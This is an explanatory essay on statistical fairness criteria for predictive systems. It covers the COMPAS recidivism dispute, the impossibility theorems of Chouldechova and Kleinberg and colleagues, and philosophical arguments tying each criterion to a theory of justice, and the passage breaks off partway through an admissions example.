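# The values in statistical fairness criteria, and who may choose among them

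## What do the fairness criteria measure, and why can they not all be met?

A statistical fairness criterion requires some statistic of a predictive system's predictions or decisions to be equal across groups that differ in race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. The statistic might be the share of applicants the system accepts, or the share of creditworthy people it turns down. These criteria apply to tools that rank job applicants, approve loans, select patients for treatment or predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.

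Researchers in educational testing worked out close relatives of today's fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. T. Anne Cleary tested a college entrance exam by checking whether knowing a student's race improved a prediction of grades from the exam score. Robert Thorndike wanted the share of people selected in each group to match the share who would succeed. Computer scientists have since proposed dozens more criteria, most of them variants of a few. The subject reached a wide public only in 2016, in a dispute over a tool used in Florida's courts that met one criterion and failed another on the same data. Several groups of researchers then proved that the two criteria generally conflict, so whoever builds or buys such a system has to choose which one to give up.

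### From a score to a decision

Most of these systems begin by computing a score, a number that is supposed to rise with the probability that a person has or will develop some trait. One example is the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A clinic that treats everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no. The choice of threshold depends on which kind of mistake is worse. If a false alarm is much worse than a miss, the threshold should be high.

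The final decision is separate from the score and the flag. A judge may release a defendant despite a high score, and a flag may lead to jail in one county and a place in drug treatment in another. The criteria below can apply to the score, the flag or the final decision, and it helps to keep track of which.

Once the truth is known, every person falls into one of four cells, which statisticians call the confusion matrix.

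| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Does not have the trait | True negative | False positive |
| Has the trait | False negative | True positive |

The rates that matter are all calculated from these four counts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who lack the trait. The false discovery rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people flagged. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the trait, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate. The base rate, p, is the share of the whole group that has the trait, whatever the system does.

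### Five criteria

Y = 1 means that a person has the trait, and Ŷ = 1 means that the system flags them. S is the person's score, G is their group, and a and b are any two groups.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence, requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The formula for statistical parity does not include the true outcome Y, so an office can check the criterion without finding out who had the trait. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, connect this convenience with the criterion's wide use in legal and professional frameworks. A looser version, which some writers link to the 80 per cent rule in American discrimination law, allows one group's selection rate to fall to four fifths of another's but no lower.

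Two further criteria, equal opportunity and equalised odds, come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They objected that statistical parity would let a firm hire qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another so long as the percentages matched, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Equal opportunity looks only at people who have the trait and requires the same true positive rate in each group:

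P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Equalised odds, or separation, adds the same condition for people who lack the trait, which makes the false positive rates equal as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

Predictive parity reverses the order of the question. It starts from the people flagged and requires the same share of them to be truly positive in each group:

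P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Calibration within groups extends this thought to the whole range of scores. Among people with score s, the share who turn out positive must be s in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

If a calibrated tool gives a hundred Black defendants and a hundred white defendants a score of 0.7, about seventy in each group will reoffend. Calibration is a different criterion from predictive parity and does not guarantee it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, everyone flagged in one group scored 0.9, and everyone flagged in the other scored 0.6. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90 per cent of flagged people in the first group will reoffend, compared with 60 per cent in the second.

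What equal opportunity protects against depends on which outcome is labelled "positive" and what a positive prediction leads to. Hardt and colleagues had lending in mind, where the positive is the applicant who will repay, and a positive prediction brings a loan. Equal opportunity then protects creditworthy applicants from a refusal that depends on their group. In bail, the positive is the person who will reoffend, and a flag may mean jail. The same formula then requires only that the tool flag future offenders at equal rates across groups, which protects nobody from wrongful detention. The condition that bears on that harm is an equal false positive rate. Labels can also differ within a field, since a lender who builds a model to predict default instead of repayment reverses all of them. In criminal justice, some tools are meant to steer high-risk people towards help, so a flag from them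 is closer to a benefit.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It gives scores from 1 to 10, which its maker, Northpointe, labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). Race is not among the inputs. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to court and jail records, and looked for new arrests within two years. They counted any score above "low" as a flag. The method and the counts are in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

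| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica first looked at defendants who did not reoffend. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group (45 per cent) as higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent). Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score (48 per cent, against 28 per cent of Black defendants).

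Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias, and still does in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its current brand, Equivant. Its case began with the reoffending rates of defendants with a medium or high score, which were 63 per cent for the 2,174 Black defendants and 59 per cent for the 854 white defendants. Such a score therefore indicated nearly the same likelihood of reoffending for either group. The rates were also close for single scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* and found that 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants with a score of seven had reoffended.

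Both sides were right about the numbers. ProPublica had shown a violation of equalised odds, and Northpointe had shown that predictive parity roughly held. Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's cut-off for counting a score as a flag. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only "high" scores made the disparity worse, and that Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend.

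It is easy to divide by the wrong total when calculating these rates, and good sources have done so. *Algorithmic Fairness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the passage that introduces the competing measures, defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong predictions among all people predicted to have the trait, which is actually the false discovery rate. On that definition, the COMPAS figures would be 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, and ProPublica's complaint would no longer hold. ProPublica made the mirror-image mistake in a later article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, which says that white defendants with low scores reoffended far more often than Black defendants with low scores. Its own table gives 29 per cent for the white defendants and 35 per cent for the Black defendants. The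 correct comparison is among defendants who reoffended, where white defendants had more often received a low score than Black defendants.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters had applied the two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, and so kept over 40 per cent too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The false positive rates do not change, because they count only people who did not reoffend, but the share of flagged people who reoffended must be lower than either side reported. The data also use new arrests as the measure of reoffending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could produce more arrests for the same conduct, which would distort the recorded base rates.

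### Why the numbers could not agree

None of these corrections would have reconciled the two sides. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed why with a single equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction, whether a person or an algorithm makes it.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. There are pN people with the trait, and the system flags TPR × pN of them; these are the true positives. Among flagged people the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, simply by the definition of PPV. So the number of false positives is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. To get the false positive rate, divide by the (1 − p)N people who lack the trait. N cancels, and what remains is

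FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are the same for both. If their base rates differ, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too, except in the trivial case where there are no false positives.

Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50 per cent and 20 per cent.

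| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Share of group flagged | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |

In both groups, there is one false alarm for every four correct flags. But group A has more correct flags, so it also has more false alarms, and it has fewer people without the trait. A person without the trait is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in the other group.

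Suppose someone insists that group A's false positive rate match group B's 5 per cent. The system could discard three out of every four flags in group A at random. This would leave 100 true positives and 25 false ones, so the PPV would stay at 0.8 and the false positive rates would match, but the true positive rate in group A would drop from 80 per cent to 20. Alternatively, the system could wrongly flag another 120 people in group B, raising its false positive rate to 20 per cent without changing its true positive rate. Only half the flags in group B would then be correct. A much better predictor for group A would also equalise the false positive rates, keeping the true positive rate at 80 per cent with only 25 false positives. But group A's PPV would then be 0.94, higher than group B's 0.8, so predictive parity would fail.

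The system in the table also fails statistical parity, since it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B. The share of a group that a system flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, these shares are equal only when TPR equals FPR, which means the system flags people with the trait as often as people without it. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that meets both statistical parity and equalised odds this way. Among both younger and older workers, it preselects 30 per cent of the applicants who will repay and 30 per cent of those who will not, so it identifies who will repay no better than a random draw would.

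The COMPAS figures fit the same equation. The base rates in ProPublica's data were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so the factor p/(1 − p) was about 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. That factor alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The higher true positive rate for Black defendants, 72 per cent against 52 per cent, widened the gap further, and their slightly higher PPV narrowed it a little.

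The equation alone allows the imbalance to appear in either kind of error. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain why it appeared in false positives. If the same share of each group reoffends within the "low" category, and likewise within the "medium or high" category, then the group that reoffends more overall must have a larger share of its members in the higher category. Some of those members will not reoffend, and they are the false positives.

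According to the ProPublica follow-up, Chouldechova later tried the opposite arrangement, changing how the scores were read so that COMPAS erred equally often about Black and white defendants. The PPV stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants. ProPublica presented this as an improvement in accuracy, but if the Black error rates were changed to match the white ones, the tool would flag only about half of Black reoffenders, down from 72 per cent. Such adjustments generally need a different threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to choose these thresholds while losing as little accuracy as possible. The usual objection is that the system then openly treats people differently by group.

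### The theorem for scores

The fairness criteria conflict even when a graded score is not converted into a yes or a no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions on a score: calibration within groups; balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the trait receive the same average score in each group; and balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who lack the trait. The two balance conditions restate equalised odds for scores. The paper proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

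The reasoning is short enough to give. Let x be the average score of people with the trait and y the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the same x and y must satisfy this equation for two different values of p, and the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Everyone with the trait then scores one and everyone else scores zero, which is perfect prediction.

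When base rates are equal, all three conditions can be met, but meeting them is still hard. The sure way is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the two exceptions, equal base rates or perfect prediction. COMPAS is close to neither, since the base rates in Broward County differed by twelve percentage points and ProPublica estimated that the tool ranked a random pair of defendants correctly about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

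*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) collects other results that extend the pattern. Equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration, and any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ. In practice, ordinary training for accuracy tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated for each group, as the *Classification* chapter shows with a model trained on American census data. A builder who never thinks about fairness criteria will therefore usually end up with calibration and unequal error rates.

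### What does not follow

Some of the fairness criteria can be met together, so these results do not prove that fairness is impossible, though people often cite them as proof of it. The system in the worked example satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity, even though the groups' base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, but it cannot also have equal false positive rates.

The theorem also depends on prediction being imperfect and base rates being unequal, which Erman, Furendal and Möller call its background conditions in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*. People can act on some of the causes of unequal base rates. *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) argues on this ground that fairness may become feasible over time, through collective efforts to remove the inequalities that feed into local decisions. The conflict is therefore not a fixed feature of justice,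 although this is little help to a court that has to set bail now.

To conclude from unequal statistics that unfairness is unavoidable, one must also assume that fairness requires each of the conflicting criteria, which no theorem can prove. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that, of the usual criteria, fairness requires only calibration within groups, so on his view there is no trade-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports Green and Hu's complaint that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that an algorithm's statistics are the right thing to examine at all.

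The proofs also do not establish which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Some writers choose a criterion according to how the tool will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a physician reads. These suggestions are sensible, but each depends on a judgement from outside the mathematics about which mistake wrongs people most.

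The consequences of a high-risk flag are also a matter of choice. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a flag raises the penalty from a minimum to a maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the gap in their false positive rates times the increase in penalty. With the COMPAS rates, and a flag that adds 30 days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about six and a half days more than their white counterparts. Because this disparity depends on the penalty, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who thought it hard to call a rule equitable if its scores meant different things for different races, proposed that courts consider replacing money bail with something like electronic monitoring. Every rate in the table would stay the same, but a false positive would no longer put anyone in jail.

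## How can an equation express a view of justice?

A false positive rate measures how often one kind of mistake occurs. Explaining why two groups' rates ought to be equal requires a view of justice, which involves judging what people stand to gain or lose from a decision and what would entitle one person to more than another. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) expresses both judgements in a single formula. Defining the formula's variables differently produces different fairness criteria, so anyone who proposes a criterion can be asked to justify the judgements behind it.

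### Equal claims and equal prospects

The formula has three variables. U, for utility, measures how much a decision benefits or harms a person. J is the justifier, the feature that makes it acceptable, on a given view of justice, for people to end up with different amounts. It might be need on one view and effort or contribution on another. G is the person's group, and only groups that matter across much of social life count, such as those defined by race or sex. The principle is then

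E[U | J = j, G = g] = E[U | J = j, G = g′] for every j

where E stands for the average, or expected, value. People with equal claims must have the same average benefit whichever group they belong to.

Loi and colleagues had in mind procedures like a criminal trial, where there is a right result but no sure way of reaching it. Courts will convict some innocent people, and every such conviction is unjust. On their account, whether the procedure is also unfair depends on how its mistakes are distributed between groups. If courts convict 30 per cent of innocent Black men and 20 per cent of innocent white men, the procedure is unfair, even if something other than race causes the gap. A similar gap between people born on odd and even dates would be bad luck for some of them but not unfair, because birth dates do not divide society into groups.

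The argument for treating the two gaps differently rests mostly on intuition, as the paper acknowledges. The principle is also necessary for fairness but not sufficient. If a lottery decided the verdicts in trials, innocent people of every group would run the same risk of conviction, which would satisfy the principle, but many of them would still be convicted.

### Three readings of one loan decision

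Let D = 1 if a bank grants a loan and Y = 1 if the applicant would repay it. The bank lends to everyone it predicts will repay, so D takes the place of the prediction Ŷ in the usual definitions.

Suppose first that there is no justifier. Every applicant then has an equal claim, and the condition J = j drops out of the formula. If the benefit is simply the loan, U = D. Because D is always 0 or 1, its average in a group is the share of the group that gets a loan:

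E[D | G = g] = P(D = 1 | G = g)

Statistical parity requires this to be equal across groups. Loi and colleagues do not cover this case, but *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) derives it from nearly the same variables.

Now suppose that being able to repay is what gives a person a claim to credit, so J = Y, while the benefit is still the loan. The quantity to equalise becomes

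E[D | Y = j, G = g] = P(D = 1 | Y = j, G = g)

For j = 1 this is the true positive rate, and for j = 0 the false positive rate. The principle applies to every value of j, so each rate must be equal across groups, which is equalised odds. Someone who thinks that only people who would repay have claims that matter can drop j = 0, which leaves equal opportunity.

The last reading swaps the two roles. The bank's decision becomes the justifier, J = D, and the benefit is the true outcome, U = Y:

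E[Y | D = j, G = g] = P(Y = 1 | D = j, G = g)

For j = 1, this is the share of borrowers who repay, and equalising it gives predictive parity. For j = 0, a matching condition applies to the applicants the bank refuses.

In this version of the earlier worked example, the two groups of 1,000 people are loan applicants, and flagging someone now means giving them a loan. In group A, 500 people would repay, and in group B, 200 would.

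| Justifier | Benefit | People compared | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Getting a loan | All applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Ability to repay | Getting a loan | Those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Ability to repay | Getting a loan | Those who would default | 20% | 5% |
| The bank's decision | Being able to repay | Borrowers | 80% | 80% |
| The bank's decision | Being able to repay | Refused applicants | 20% | 5% |

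Two critics could judge the same 700 loans differently. A critic who thinks all applicants have an equal claim to credit will object to the first row. A critic who thinks that claim depends on repayment will have no complaint on behalf of group B's good borrowers, though future defaulters are more likely to get loans in group A.

The third reading is the hardest to believe, because it lets the bank's own decision determine what a person has a claim to. Loi and colleagues illustrate it with a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and advises the riskier ones against it. The benefit is surviving the race. They borrow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that people who ignore a fair warning have a weaker complaint when things go wrong, so the advice determines the strength of each driver's claim. Fairness then requires that drivers who received the same advice face the same risk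 of death in every group. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this theory of justice ad hoc, to show that the reading is possible.

Treating Y as the benefit also conflicts with Loi and colleagues' claim that a lottery satisfies their principle whichever groups one compares. If the bank drew lots, about half of group A's borrowers would repay and only a fifth of group B's. This reading also stretches the principle, which is about what a procedure distributes, because the bank distributes loans and not the ability to repay them.

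Equalised odds has a more natural example. A city gives cash to families to keep children in school, and justice requires that the money go to all the children who would otherwise drop out, and only to them. Need is the justifier and cash is the benefit. But if Black children are more likely to drop out and the city meets equalised odds, the Black children it turns away will drop out more often than the white children it turns away. The paper accepts this, arguing that every available choice has some such consequence. It also calls the cases in which fairness requires either equalised odds or predictive parity "highly special", because the decision or the true outcome must capture the whole benefit or the whole claim, and the recorded outcomes must be free of bias.

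### What a loan is worth

Setting U equal to D treats a loan as equally good for everyone who gets one. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* drops this assumption and gives a separate value to each combination of decision and outcome. Suppose a loan that the borrower repays is worth 1 to the borrower, a refusal is worth 0, and a default costs k. With no justifier, the average benefit in a group with base rate p is

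p × TPR − k × (1 − p) × FPR

At k = 1, the average is 0.30 in group A and 0.12 in group B, so group A does better. At k = 4, the average is zero in both groups. At k = 5, it is −0.10 in group A and −0.04 in group B, so group A is worse off even though it has more loans. Statistical parity does not account for these differences, because it corresponds to the assumption that a loan is worth as much to someone who will default as to someone who will repay.

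Equalised odds is less sensitive to the cost of default because, when J = Y, the formula compares defaulters only with defaulters, and k multiplies both sides of the equation. Equal opportunity has its own assumptions. For lending to men and women, the paper states that a loan must be worth the same to each sex, only people who would repay can have a claim, and what happens to those who default must not count.

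### Patterns other than equality

All the criteria so far require equality, and one can achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* therefore treats equality as one pattern among several, each of which uses the groups' average benefits:

| Pattern | What it requires |
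|---|---|
| Equality | The average benefit is the same in every group |
| Maximin | No other decision rule would give the worst-off group a higher average |
| Priority | The rule maximises w × (average of the worst-off group) + (average of the other group), with w greater than 1 |
| Sufficiency | Every group's average reaches a threshold t |

The paper's main example is a new cancer drug. Patients who tolerate it are cured and lose no healthy life, those who suffer side effects lose 0.8 of a year, and untreated patients lose 0.4. Treatment is therefore worth the risk only if a patient's chance of tolerating the drug is above one half, which is also the hospital's cut-off. Researchers tested the drug mostly on majority patients, and minority patients tolerate it less often, so the hospital treats fewer of them.

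To satisfy statistical parity, the hospital would have to equalise treatment rates by treating minority patients below the cut-off, refusing majority patients above it, or both. A minority patient with a 30 per cent chance of tolerating the drug would expect to lose 0.56 of a year with treatment and 0.4 without it. A majority patient with a 70 per cent chance would expect to lose 0.24 with treatment and 0.4 without it. Equal treatment rates could therefore leave both groups worse off, and the maximin pattern rules out achieving equality at the minority's expense.

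Optimising for a fairness score built from group averages can produce decisions about individuals that are hard to defend. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) works out which decision rules give the best possible trade-off between such a score and the decision-maker's goals. The best rules apply a separate threshold to each group, but with some fairness scores, some of these rules select people below the threshold and pass over those above it. A bank could then reach an excellent trade-off while choosing applicants who are less likely to repay over others in the same group who are more likely to.

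### Equality of opportunity, formal and substantive

One can also start from theories of justice and look for criteria that fit them. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) does this for equality of opportunity, the political ideal that morally irrelevant facts such as race or parents' wealth should not decide who gets desirable positions.

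Formal equality of opportunity concerns a single competition, which must be open to everyone and decided by relevant qualifications. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society where any child may compete to become a warrior but only the children of warriors receive training. The contest is formally fair, but the warriors' children win it. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people have fair chances to acquire the qualifications.

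Arif Khan and colleagues match calibration and predictive parity with the formal version of equal opportunity, because both criteria test whether people with the same qualifications fare alike. They match equal error rates with a version that the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus", which corrects a test that underestimates some groups. They interpret the conflict between the criteria as one between two ideas of a fair contest, rewarding what people have already achieved and estimating how well they will do. No contest can satisfy both ideas when people have had unequal chances in life.

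Their college admissions example shows how much of the substantive ideal the usual criteria leave out. Group A has lower test scores than group B because its members grew up with fewer advantages. The formal approach applies a single cut-off, which excludes nearly all of group A. The formal-plus approach lowers the cut-off for group A to correct the test's error. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities that people did not choose, could use the economist John Roemer's method of comparing each applicant with others from the same background. Alice from group A and Bob from group B rank equally high within their own groups, so both get in. The Rawlsian approach also admits both, but it gives Alice tutoring and a scholarship, which a confusion matrix does not record, so that her later prospects match Bob's.

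The match between calibration and formal equality of opportunity is weaker than it looks. Arif Khan and colleagues treat Y as the good that people receive, so under calibration, people with the same score have equal chances of receiving it. But in lending, Y is repayment, while the good is the loan. A bank that applies one cut-off to everybody makes the same decision for people with the same score, whether or not the score is calibrated.

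Other writers have matched the same criteria with different theories. In a 2019 paper, Heidari, Loi and two colleagues linked statistical parity and equalised odds to John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. Arif Khan and colleagues reject this link, arguing that Rawls's principle concerns prospects over a lifetime and that a condition on one decision cannot substitute for it.

### From Rawls to a single criterion

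A theory of justice would be more useful here if it could settle which criterion to adopt. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) tries to do this with Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Buijsman argues that a lender should find out which kind of error most harms the worst-off and monitor the rate of that error.

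Buijsman concludes that in lending this is the false positive, a loan that the borrower cannot repay. Part of the evidence comes from simulations by Liu and colleagues, in which enforcing statistical parity often left the disadvantaged group poorer because more of its members defaulted. Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on mortgage applications and then reduced its bias. The gap in approval rates fell from 17.4 to 1.46 per cent, and approvals for Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, but the overall false positive rate rose by 362 per cent. Zou and Khern-am-nuai did not report how many of the new Black borrowers would default, so Buijsman's claim that these borrowers lost out on balance is an estimate.

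The recommended criterion depends on the setting. For diagnosis, Buijsman expects missed cases to do the most harm and favours equal false negative rates. Jobs and education fall under fair equality of opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle in Rawls's theory. For these, Buijsman favours statistical parity, or a version that compares only people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Buijsman admits that health might belong under either principle, so even someone who accepts Rawls's theory could be unsure which of the two criteria a hospital should use.

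A more serious problem is that the difference principle is about how well off people are, but the criterion only requires two rates to be equal. The bank in the loan example could equalise its false positive rates by making more loans in group B to people who will default, which would meet the criterion but leave group B poorer. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, reply that lenders also try to be accurate, which should keep the rates low, and that if equal rates did not serve the disadvantaged group, the lender could maximise that group's financial position directly. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the group's welfare the real standard and equal false positive rates only a proxy for it. Buijsman concedes that lenders usually lack the data to estimate that welfare.

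The argument also holds only if Rawls's theory is right and applies to a bank. Rawls wrote his principles for the institutions of a whole society. Buijsman extends them to companies, arguing that a society cannot meet them if only its government tries to. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that the earlier paper's only defence of choosing Rawls's theory over its rivals is that the theory is influential.

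### Individuals and groups

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, raise the objection that theories of distributive justice usually concern individuals, whereas statistical fairness criteria compare groups. An egalitarian wants equally deserving people to have equal amounts, but two groups can have the same average while the people in them have very different amounts. If egalitarianism is about individuals, a criterion that compares groups cannot express it mathematically.

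Replacing "individual" with "group" in a theory causes more serious problems for the other patterns. Suppose the threshold for sufficiency is what a person needs to survive. In one group, 95 per cent of people are just above the threshold and the rest are far below it, so the average is below it. In another, 95 per cent are just below the threshold and a few people are very rich, so the average is above it. A test of group averages would fail the first group and pass the second, where almost everyone has too little to survive. Maximin has a similar defect, because a rule that helps only the group with the lowest average will miss the poorest people if they belong to a group that is comfortable on average. The group versions in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* are open to this objection because they also use averages.

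Rawls is a partial exception, because he explains the difference principle using the average expectations of social classes and a "representative" member of the worst-off class. But his groups are defined by economic position, and fairness criteria usually compare races or sexes. Buijsman therefore suggests that lenders also monitor the effect on people of low socio-economic status.

Hertweck and colleagues still see a narrower use for the criteria. No real system achieves the ideal distribution, and the criteria address only whether its failures fall more heavily on some groups, not how far it falls short overall. Suppose a teacher gives a C to every member of a small minority who deserves a B, and a B to everyone else who deserves one. A test of individual equality might miss the bias because grades across the class barely vary, but comparing group averages would expose it. A bank clerk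 who tosses a coin for every loan, by contrast, favours no group but treats equally deserving applicants very differently.

This is the most convincing account of what group criteria are for, and it agrees with the formula of Loi and colleagues, which also starts from an ideal outcome and examines how mistakes are distributed. The criteria still depend on a theory of justice, because the ideal determines what counts as a mistake. If the ideal is that everyone should reach a threshold, we compare the share of each group that reaches it. If the ideal is maximin, one might compare the poorest 5 per cent of each group. Hertweck and colleagues also leave open whether the rate of mistakes must be equal across groups or only low in each one. On the second view, if it is enough for 80 per cent of every group to reach the threshold, it is acceptable for 95 per cent of one group to do so.

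### Matching without embodying

The same criterion can fit different theories of justice, so a criterion does not embody any one of them. Equalised odds suits both a city that gives money according to need and a teacher who gives grades according to merit, because in each case the true outcome happens to record what matters under the theory. A single theory can also lead to different criteria, as when Buijsman applies Rawls's theory to banks, hospitals and employers.

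Insurance shows how much the added assumptions matter. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe work by Baumann and Loi on two kinds of solidarity among policyholders. In car insurance, people who face similar risks share the cost of accidents. Fairness then requires that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to, which is close to predictive parity. In health insurance, the idea is often that everyone shares everyone's risks, so the healthy and the sick should pay the same. Even if an insurer had identical data on its customers in both businesses, it would have to decide which kind of solidarity to offer before it could choose a criterion.

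## What does statistical parity assume about groups and what they are owed?

A college that admits 30 per cent of one group's applicants and 15 per cent of another's fails statistical parity, whatever the applicants' grades. Anyone who objects to this gap needs a reason to think the groups should have been admitted at the same rate.

The reason may be factual, for example that the groups are alike in the relevant ability and the college's tests make one of them look worse. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sets out a common form of this argument, in which individuals differ in ability and ambition but the differences cancel out across large groups, so a gap between groups must come from something else. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity on similar grounds where the recorded outcome can't be trusted.

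One can also accept that the groups now differ in ability but still object to unequal rates, because injustice, such as worse schools, caused the difference. Equal rates are then a correction, not an estimate of anyone's ability. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls this kind of criterion "non-conservative", because meeting it often means changing the status quo.

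Or one may want the people selected to resemble the population, as with a jury, however the groups came to differ. Bargh and colleagues prove that demographic representativeness, as they define it, is the same condition as statistical parity. Bayes' rule shows why. Group a's share of the people selected is

P(G = a | Ŷ = 1) = P(G = a) × P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) / P(Ŷ = 1)

which equals its share of the pool exactly when its selection rate equals the overall rate. But the pool contains only the people who apply. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the college admits 10 per cent of each. If it then discourages a random half of one group from applying, that group's share of the places falls from a half to a third, and parity still holds. *Relative notions of fairness* makes the same point about calibration and equal error rates. Anyone who values representation for its own sake therefore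 needs a target for the whole population, not just for applicants.

### One admissions decision under two assumptions

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish three spaces, each with a measure of how far apart its members are. The construct space contains the qualities a college would like to base its decision on, such as intelligence or perseverance, which nobody can observe directly. The observed space contains what the college can measure, such as scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. The decision space contains the outcomes, here admission and refusal.

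Because the construct space is hidden, the college has to assume something about it. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that measurement barely changes the distance between any two people. If d is the true distance between applicants x and y, and d̂ the distance between their measurements, then for some small ε

|d(x, y) − d̂(x̂, ŷ)| ≤ ε for every x and y

"We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the true qualities. Friedler and colleagues define "nearly the same" as a Wasserstein distance below a threshold ε. This distance is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their group's distribution to match the other's.

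Suppose group A's SAT scores average 100 points less than group B's, and the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The college admits everyone who scores at least 1500, which is 30 per cent of group B and 15 per cent of group A. The fair cut-off for group A depends on where the 100 points came from:

| Source of the 100-point gap | Cut-off for group A | Share of group A admitted | Equal admission rates would be |
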